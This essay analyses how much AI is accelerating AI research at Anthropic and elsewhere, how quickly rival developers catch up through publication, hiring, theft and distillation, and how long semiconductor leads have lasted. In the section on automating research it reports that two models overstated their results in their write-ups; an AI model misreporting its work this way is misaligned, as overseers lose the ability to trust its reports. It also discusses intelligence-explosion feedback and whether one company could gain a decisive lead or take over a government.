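AI improves both because software gets better and because companies keep training models with more compute. If software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, software improving 1.8 times as fast makes AI overall improve only 1.4 times as fast.

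| Measure | Increase | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8x | Every line counts equally |
| Output per researcher | 2.8x | Coding took half of a researcher's time |
| Speed of software research | 1.8x | No extra compute for experiments |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.4x | Software supplied half of earlier progress |

The 8x that this calculation starts from may be too high. In a METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as long for the same functions, the true increase is 4.4x, and Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to about 2x. Engineers also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. But AI probably also helps with work other than coding, which the calculation leaves out. Kwa's central estimate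 is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

Staff give higher estimates when companies ask them directly. According to Kwa, the median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 survey said AI had raised output fourfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports of about 12x by November. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

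Developers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. METR now thinks AI probably does make developers faster, but its later experiment could not measure the gain well (METR, 2026). METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time each task.

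### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of AI progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around 15 Anthropic employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

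METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

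Much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public data alone can be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. A forum user replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast fitted it quite well.

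Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

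One such factor could be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and that reasoning models seemed to be driving it. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced these models in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to help much. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because of the same benefit. If so, its faster progress would be mostly catch-up, and we should not expect it to keep accelerating.

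This would also fit METR's finding that the speed-up was only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggested two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other developers tune their models more heavily to benchmarks.

More compute for experiments may also explain some of the speed-up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. A rival with enough money could buy the same compute, even without Anthropic's models.

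If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, Anthropic's researchers must have become far more productive than Kwa estimated in July. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, calculates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Her estimate is close to what staff report, but it depends on the same uncertain 80%.

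### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

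Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was more positive a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term broadly. Some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI development, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or no human involvement (METR, 2026). His remark could be true even if AI has not raised the rate of progress, since AI may be doing work that would otherwise have required more people. I give the October figures more weight because they include a measurement of progress over time.

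OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly described what their AI can do. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, where "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

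These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the company's models improve. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed if people still had to do the slowest parts.

### Can AI do research without people?

AI is better at coding than at the parts of research that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed no useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

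*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method. People had recently found a good method, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

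*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests are small, and newer models may do better. But the tests suggest that today's speed-up comes from AI helping people carry out their ideas, rather than from AI having better ideas. METR's study of Anthropic supports this. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

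### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. For progress to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that this effect would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now.

Naam bases this on a model of how strongly better AI feeds back into AI development. The inputs to such a model are how much a better AI raises research productivity, how much the extra research improves the software, and how much the better software improves the AI. He argues that impressive gains in AI output bring sharply diminishing returns in research, and that developers already need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. He also uses OpenAI's internal data as evidence that the feedback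 is weak.

The growth equation in the previous section gives a rough way to compare his estimate with METR's. Let k be the strength of the feedback as a fraction of what self-sustaining progress would need. If compute and the number of human researchers keep growing steadily, AI's help eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1 / (1 − k)

If the feedback is five times too weak, k is 0.2 and progress would be 1.25 times as fast. If it is ten times too weak, progress would be only 1.1 times as fast.

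METR's main figures imply stronger feedback. If progress has doubled in speed and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. That gives k = 0.44, so the feedback would need to be only about 2.3 times stronger. But if we use the 1.4x estimate for all developers and attribute half of the increase to AI, k falls to 0.17. The feedback would then need to be six times stronger, which is within Naam's range. Naam's conclusion depends largely on how much of Anthropic's speed-up is real and how much of it AI caused.

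Both values of k could be too low, because the formula describes the eventual steady pace of progress, and AI's help may still be increasing. Naam's estimate also predates METR's study. One of his arguments in September was that there were no signs of acceleration, which would be hard to maintain if METR is right. He says he could be wrong and asks for better data. Measurements showing that each new model raises research productivity by more than the last would be strong evidence against his view.

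Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers early automation of AI research much more likely after METR's study, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely. Researchers have already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running into a compute bottleneck, which he takes as evidence against the most pessimistic views of such bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious one that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

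### Forecasts and scores

Recent benchmark scores suggest faster progress. Anthropic's best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 161 in June to 174 in November, or about 31 points a year. OpenAI's rose from 160 in April to about 174 in November, or about 25 points a year. Both rates are well above OpenAI's July trend of 14.3 points a year. About three points of each increase may come from changes to the scale, and two scores are too few to estimate a trend well, but both rates would still be above the July trend without those three points.

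Forecasters have also tended to expect too little progress. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. But cautious forecasts aren't always wrong, even when progress has recently been fast. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low. The best public models reached up to 27 hours in November, on a harder set of tasks, so her original forecast was quite close.

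*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally does whole projects without people. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

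Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep more AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was that selling such a system would help competitors. Ten mentioned that a company could use the compute for its own research instead. Companies also have a reason to sell, since they need revenue and investment, as ten participants pointed out. The sample is not representative, because 157 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and some were chosen because they had written about self-improving AI.

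### What a three-month lead is worth now

We can use these estimates to calculate how much a leader improves before a rival three months behind reaches its current level. For the table, we assume that time horizons used to double every 4.3 months (METR's January estimate for models since 2023) and that a speed-up shortens the doubling time in proportion.

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Value of a three-month lead | Lead needed for 10x |
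|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 4.3 months | 1.6x | 14 months |
| 1.4x (METR, all developers) | 3.1 months | 2.0x | 10 months |
| 2x (METR, Anthropic) | 2.2 months | 2.6x | 7 months |
| 3x (high figure for Anthropic) | 1.4 months | 4.3x | 5 months |

For a three-month lead to put a company 10x ahead, progress would have to be 4.8 times as fast as before the speed-up, or 9.5 times as fast for 100x. No developer has measured a speed-up close to either figure. But Cotra warns that, by a simple extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, so the table could soon be out of date.

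A company could also get further ahead if only its own progress sped up. If Anthropic and OpenAI had started level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had doubled its pace, Anthropic would have been ahead by a year of progress at the old pace by October 2026, a 6.9-fold lead in time horizon. In fact, their best public models were about equal in November. Anthropic had started behind, and OpenAI's progress had sped up too. Other developers are also trying to automate their research, including in China. The lead developer of Xiaomi's AI model predicted in March that models improving themselves would be the field's main trend in the coming year, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

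## How fast do rivals catch up, and can a leader prevent it?

Rivals have matched several major AI advances within about four to seven months of their release. A leader can lengthen that delay by keeping its best models to itself, but it gives up revenue that would pay for chips. How much a delay helps the leader depends on how fast everyone is improving. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that faster progress would let a single company build a decisive lead even if AI developed gradually, but he later found a mistake in a key step of that argument.

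### Secret ideas and public ones

Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads that long.

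He used a toy model to show how a company could keep a lead. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use every public idea plus its own secret ones, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader can draw on everyone's published work while its own stock of secrets grows faster than anyone else's, so it can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined.

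The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If much of the leader's progress comes from public ideas, those ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars. As the wind gets stronger, the second car takes less time to cover the distance between them.

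Suppose rivals pick up 90 public ideas a year and the leader has 90 secret ones, which gives it a 12-month lead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, rivals pick up 900 a year, and the same 90 secrets give the leader a lead of only 1.2 months. If a tenth of the leader's new ideas are secret, it adds 100 secrets a year and would need about eight years to rebuild a 12-month lead, even if its rivals discovered nothing themselves.

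But the capability ratio doesn't have to shrink. If each idea improves AI by the same percentage, 90 secrets multiply capability by the same amount at either pace. A 12-month lead, which now means a 10x longer time horizon, would still mean 10x after the speed-up, but it would last about five weeks instead of a year. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore a stronger argument against lasting dominance than against a brief 10x lead.

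He still thinks a company could gain a decisive lead if it did enough of the relevant research, and he guesses that 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. In the example above, raising the leader's secret share from 10% to 30% cuts the time it needs to rebuild a 12-month lead from eight years to about two.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he did not expect this of a company, because companies must trade for physical equipment and one another's private technology. A company that hoards its inventions has less money to buy these, so it falls behind companies that sell theirs. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, so it would more likely be a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo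 replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over a government through lobbying and political manoeuvring rather than by fighting it.

### How methods spread

In most industries, secrets last longer than they seem to in AI. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and of how a new product or process worked within about a year. Rivals take longer to use what they learn. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread, and found an average lag between American firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. At AI's current pace, a 3.3-year lag would give the leader a 2,000x lead in time horizon.

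AI companies can learn a lot from what their rivals publish. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though the company had made only limited information public.

Other knowledge spreads through people. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who need unpublished know-how often ask engineers at competing firms. In AI, the most valuable secrets can be very short. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Senate in April 2026 that a secret about how to train a model may take only a sentence or two, and that researchers often take such secrets to their next employer (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

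Hiring doesn't always help the follower, though. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The leaders can also read whatever the followers publish.

A product can help rivals even if its maker explains nothing, because it shows them what is possible. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that OpenAI's announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph showing that o1 performed better when it used more computing power to answer.

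Theft is the last channel, and Toner gives three recent examples. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, in a case that largely concerned Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. None of these thieves got a finished model, which would be far more valuable because anyone who stole its weights would have its capabilities at once. The weights probably fit in a file of several terabytes.

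### How quickly DeepSeek matched o1

The best-known case of catching up in AI is DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. It came out 130 days after the preview version of OpenAI's o1, according to the blog post *DeepSeek R1 broke every reasoning benchmark*, whose writer had expected open models to take 12 to 18 months to match o1. The Decoder reports that R1 did about as well as the full o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

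DeepSeek was further behind on longer tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found R1 only slightly better than o1-preview at working autonomously. On AI research tasks, it was about level with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and worse than every other leading model tested. METR concluded that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind on its tasks. A 130-day lag would now mean a 2.3x lead in time horizon, and a seven-month lag would mean a 3.8x lead.

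The 130 days also start at OpenAI's release of o1-preview, though OpenAI had the method earlier. If a company kept such a method secret, its rivals would find out later that there was something to copy.

### Distillation

It is unclear how much of R1 was DeepSeek's own work. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024. The White House's AI adviser later said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

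In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a follower can evidently start learning from a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

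In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in about two months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning about attempts to steal US AI models' secrets (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

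Some in China see the accusations as an attempt to hold the country back. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a common industry technique and says Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder".

Distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese developers stay close. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, and many times the 20 billion tokens in a comparable training set for the open model Olmo 3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference. The amount any company can gain from distillation is limited because in reinforcement learning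 a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and another model's attempts are no substitute.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation also works less well for small models. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion active parameters, that model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's own score, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

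*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without distillation, and Toner also doubts that it is the main factor. Anthropic disagrees, saying that these developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. But Anthropic competes with them and supports restricting chip sales to them, so the outside estimates deserve more weight.

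Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance was not one of the six companies that the agencies named. Comparing its progress with theirs would give some idea of how much distillation helps, although the companies also differ in money and chips.

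### Selling or hoarding

A company can prevent distillation by not selling access to its best model, but selling access brings in money for chips. Kokotajlo thought a leader could rely on investors' money for several years, as DeepMind had done. This gets harder as spending on AI grows. Suppose a leader started with three times its rival's compute and could not afford to add more, while the rival's compute grew three- to fourfold a year, in line with the world's. After two years the rival would have three to five times as much compute as the leader.

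Followers also reduce what the leader can earn. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that open-weight models already match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. It warns that companies too dependent on selling access to their models could lose their profit margins before they build other businesses. But not every follower is cheaper, as Kimi K3's less efficient reasoning showed.

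The leader could compromise by using each new model privately before selling it, though at today's lags it would have to wait about nine months to stay 10x ahead in time horizon. It could still earn money from older models, but those would compete with followers' newest ones.

A company could also sell to everyone but give its rivals worse terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models when this would be profitable for a company that controls access to AI and also competes with its own customers. The model assumes a single dominant supplier, but there were three large ones in April 2026, so a customer that got bad terms could switch to another.

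Openness creates a similar problem. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that chooses its price and how much to disclose before a competitor arrives. Its disclosures become public knowledge, which can make the competitor's model cheaper for customers to adopt.

Anthropic still sells access to its models but tries to detect distillation. Toner warns that stricter checks would also block some honest customers. The US government has promised to help, but in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese developers. According to Interconnects, stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while the best models are on sale, and any leading developer is unlikely to stop selling access soon.

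Competition makes hoarding even harder, because if one leading developer withholds its best model, another can win its customers by selling something almost as good. Forethought thinks a country would struggle to keep its technology to itself for the same reason, since its government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. A single company is better coordinated than a country, but it would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It thinks a group of countries would have a better chance, such as the United States and its allies, which already restrict chip exports and could also restrict access to AI.

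### If AI replaces the people who leak

Kokotajlo argues that secrets will be easier to keep once AI does the research. People learn secrets, change jobs and talk at a human pace, so if research goes 100 times as fast, leaks won't speed up to match. An AI-run company would also have few or no people who knew its secrets and whom a rival could hire or recruit as spies. A company with better AI could also defend its computers better.

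How much this helps depends on how quickly followers can copy:

progress the leader makes during copying = usual copying time × (leader's speed-up / follower's speed-up)

Suppose copying a method normally takes 130 days and the leader's research speeds up a hundredfold. If a follower still copied at human speed, the leader would make about 36 years of progress, measured at the old pace, before the follower finished. If AI made copying ten times as fast, that lead would shrink to about 3.6 years. If copying also became 100 times as fast, the lead would be 130 days, the same as before the speedup.

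In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson expects followers to have powerful AI too. Copying is easier than inventing because it starts with clues, such as a finished product or a public demonstration, so he sees no reason why AI would speed up copying less than inventing. He also thinks spies and hackers account for only a small part of the spread of technology. Replacing people with AI would not stop rivals from learning from what a company sells or publishes.

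Davidson adds that the leader would need help from companies that know things its AI doesn't. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait a few months for a better one from one of the leader's rivals. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around this, for example by buying ASML or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

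Kokotajlo and Davidson partly agree about a leader that is already far ahead. Kokotajlo estimates that in the *AI 2027* scenario, a project six months behind would do research about 100 times slower than the leader. Davidson accepts that copying could then be too slow to matter, but he expects followers to reach roughly equal AI once the leader's software stops improving quickly. The argument that secrets will be safer therefore applies best to a company that already has a large lead, and does less to explain how a company would get one.

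An AI-run company would also be more vulnerable to theft. A human firm spreads its know-how across thousands of people, and no rival could hire them all at once. An AI-run company would keep much of the same knowledge in its models' weights, so a rival that stole them could gain more know-how than it would from years of hiring.

### Feedback within firms and between them

Followers are also a source of ideas for the leader. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how progress inside each company combines with what companies learn from one another. For one company, the central quantity is

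R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. R works like the reproduction number of a disease. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. In the simple growth equation used earlier, R is the ratio λ/β.

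For several companies, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix. Each diagonal entry is a company's feedback on itself, and each of the others is what one company gains from another's progress. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix determines whether an improvement grows across the industry. Suppose two identical companies each have internal feedback w and gain s from the other. If we treat every development cycle as a separate round, the effect of an improvement on their combined progress is multiplied by w + s each round, while the gap it opens between them is multiplied by w − s.

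| Internal feedback (w) | Spillover (s) | Combined progress, per cycle | Gap between firms, per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | ×1.1 | ×0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0 | ×1.2 | ×1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | ×1.6 | ×0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | ×1.9 | ×1.1 |

In the second row, neither company could sustain accelerating progress alone, but together they can. The leader's advantage still disappears quickly, because most of what it gains soon reaches its rival. In the fourth row, each company could accelerate on its own, but the gap still shrinks. The gap grows only if internal feedback exceeds 1 by more than the spillover.

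Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a growing gap means a growing ratio. In the last row, a company that starts 1.8x ahead would need about 14 cycles to get 10x ahead. If it could stop all spillovers, it would need only three or four.

In this model too, a company that hoards its knowledge and cuts itself off from the others loses what it would have learned from them. Burtsev compares three invented scenarios by how long the first developer takes to reach two levels of capability, labelled AGI (artificial general intelligence) and ASI (artificial superintelligence).

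| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Rival blocs, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The closed labs take the longest to reach ASI, even though they have the shortest delay and put in more effort than the open ecosystem. But the gaps between them grow over time, because each lab keeps most of its gains to itself. A company that wants to be far ahead of its rivals might therefore prefer the closed scenario, even if it slows everyone down, including itself. The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the strengths of feedback and exchange to illustrate the model and set its starting pace from surveys that put AGI around 2050. Nobody has measured how much one AI company's progress speeds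 up another's.

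## How long have technology leads lasted in semiconductors?

Semiconductor companies have kept technical leads for about four years to more than a decade. Most of these leads were less than 4x in performance, but several gave the leader about ten times its competitors' sales. Chip-making is also one of the few industries where economists have measured how much one company's progress helps its rivals.

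### What a generation of chips is worth

Chipmakers improve their factories one process generation at a time. The generations have names such as 7 nm (nanometres) and 5 nm, which used to describe the size of features on the chip but are now only labels. Each generation fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) gives the traditional rule that making lines 30% narrower roughly doubles transistor density, since 1/0.7² is about 2.

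Recent generations have brought smaller gains. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, advertised about 1.8 times the transistor density when it went from 7 nm to 5 nm, 1.6 times from 5 nm to 3 nm, and at least 1.15 times from 3 nm to 2 nm. The last figure is for a whole chip, while the others are for logic circuits only. Together, these gains multiply to about 3.3 times. Each step also let customers make a chip 10–18% faster at the same power, or cut its power use by roughly 25–35% at the same speed. TSMC started producing 7 nm chips in 2018 and 2 nm chips in late 2025, so a generation took about two and a half years on average.

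| Measure | Gain per generation | Generations for 10x | Years for 10x | Generations for 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, traditional rule | 2x | 3.3 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Density, TSMC's last three steps | 1.5x | 5.7 | 14 | 11 |
| Energy efficiency (30% less power) | 1.43x | 6.5 | 16 | 13 |
| Speed at the same power | 1.15x | 16.5 | 41 | 33 |

At TSMC's recent pace, a chipmaker would have to be 14 years ahead of its competitors for its chips to be ten times as dense, and 40 years ahead for them to be ten times as fast. An AI developer would need to be only one year ahead to have a tenfold lead in time horizon. So a chipmaker can be years ahead and still have only a small multiple of its competitors' density or speed.

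### How Intel lost its lead

Intel had the world's best manufacturing process from the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s. It introduced two major changes to the transistor about four years before TSMC did. The first was an insulating material that leaked less current, which Intel used from 2007 and TSMC from 2011. The second was a transistor shaped like a raised fin, which Intel began producing in 2011 and TSMC in 2015. Intel said its first finned transistors were up to 37% faster at low voltage than its previous generation, or used less than half the power at the same speed. Intel's lead in density was probably shorter than four years, because TSMC had already shrunk its chips in 2014 without fins.

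At its peak, Intel sold more than 95% of server processors. This was partly because it had better factories, but also because few other companies had the right to make chips that could run software written for Intel's.

Intel lost its lead because it failed to make its next process work on time. It planned to ship 10 nm chips in 2016 but could not make them in large numbers until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation. TSMC's 7 nm process, which was about as dense as Intel's 10 nm, went into production in 2018, and its 5 nm process followed in 2020, when Intel had nothing comparable. Intel's rival AMD moved its server processors to TSMC's factories in 2019 and by 2025 was selling more than a quarter of all server processors.

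TSMC could overtake Intel without copying its secrets because orders from TSMC's own customers, including the makers of smartphone chips, paid for new factories and gave its engineers practice. A leader can therefore keep its methods secret and still lose its lead if its next big project fails.

### TSMC and its three rivals

TSMC now has a larger share of its market than ever. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at nearly $40.2 billion, or 72.5% of the contract chip-making market. Samsung was second with $3.26 billion (5.9%), and the Chinese company SMIC was third with just over $3 billion (5.4%).

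TSMC's foundry revenue was 12 times Samsung's. The ratio was 9.6 a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025), and 5.4 in 2024, based on the market shares in Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*. TSMC's technical lead is very unlikely to have doubled in two years. Demand for AI chips probably explains the increase better, since TrendForce reports that this demand kept TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm factories fully booked.

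Samsung introduces new processes at about the same time as TSMC. It started producing 3 nm chips in 2022, about six months before TSMC did. Its weakness is yield, the share of the chips on each silicon wafer that work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* reports that Samsung's main goal is still to raise the yield of its 2 nm process. If 80% of TSMC's chips worked but only 50% of Samsung's did, and their wafers cost the same to make, each working Samsung chip would cost 1.6 times as much.

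In late 2025, Intel began producing chips with a process roughly comparable to TSMC's 2 nm. But Intel mostly makes chips for itself, and it isn't on TrendForce's list of the ten largest contract manufacturers, the smallest of which had revenue of $432 million.

SMIC is much further behind. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts China's most advanced process at 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022, so its lag behind TSMC has grown from about four years to eight. By TSMC's figures, the three generations between them increase density about 3.3x and either increase speed 1.5x or cut power by two-thirds. Even an eight-year lead is therefore well below 10x on each of these measures.

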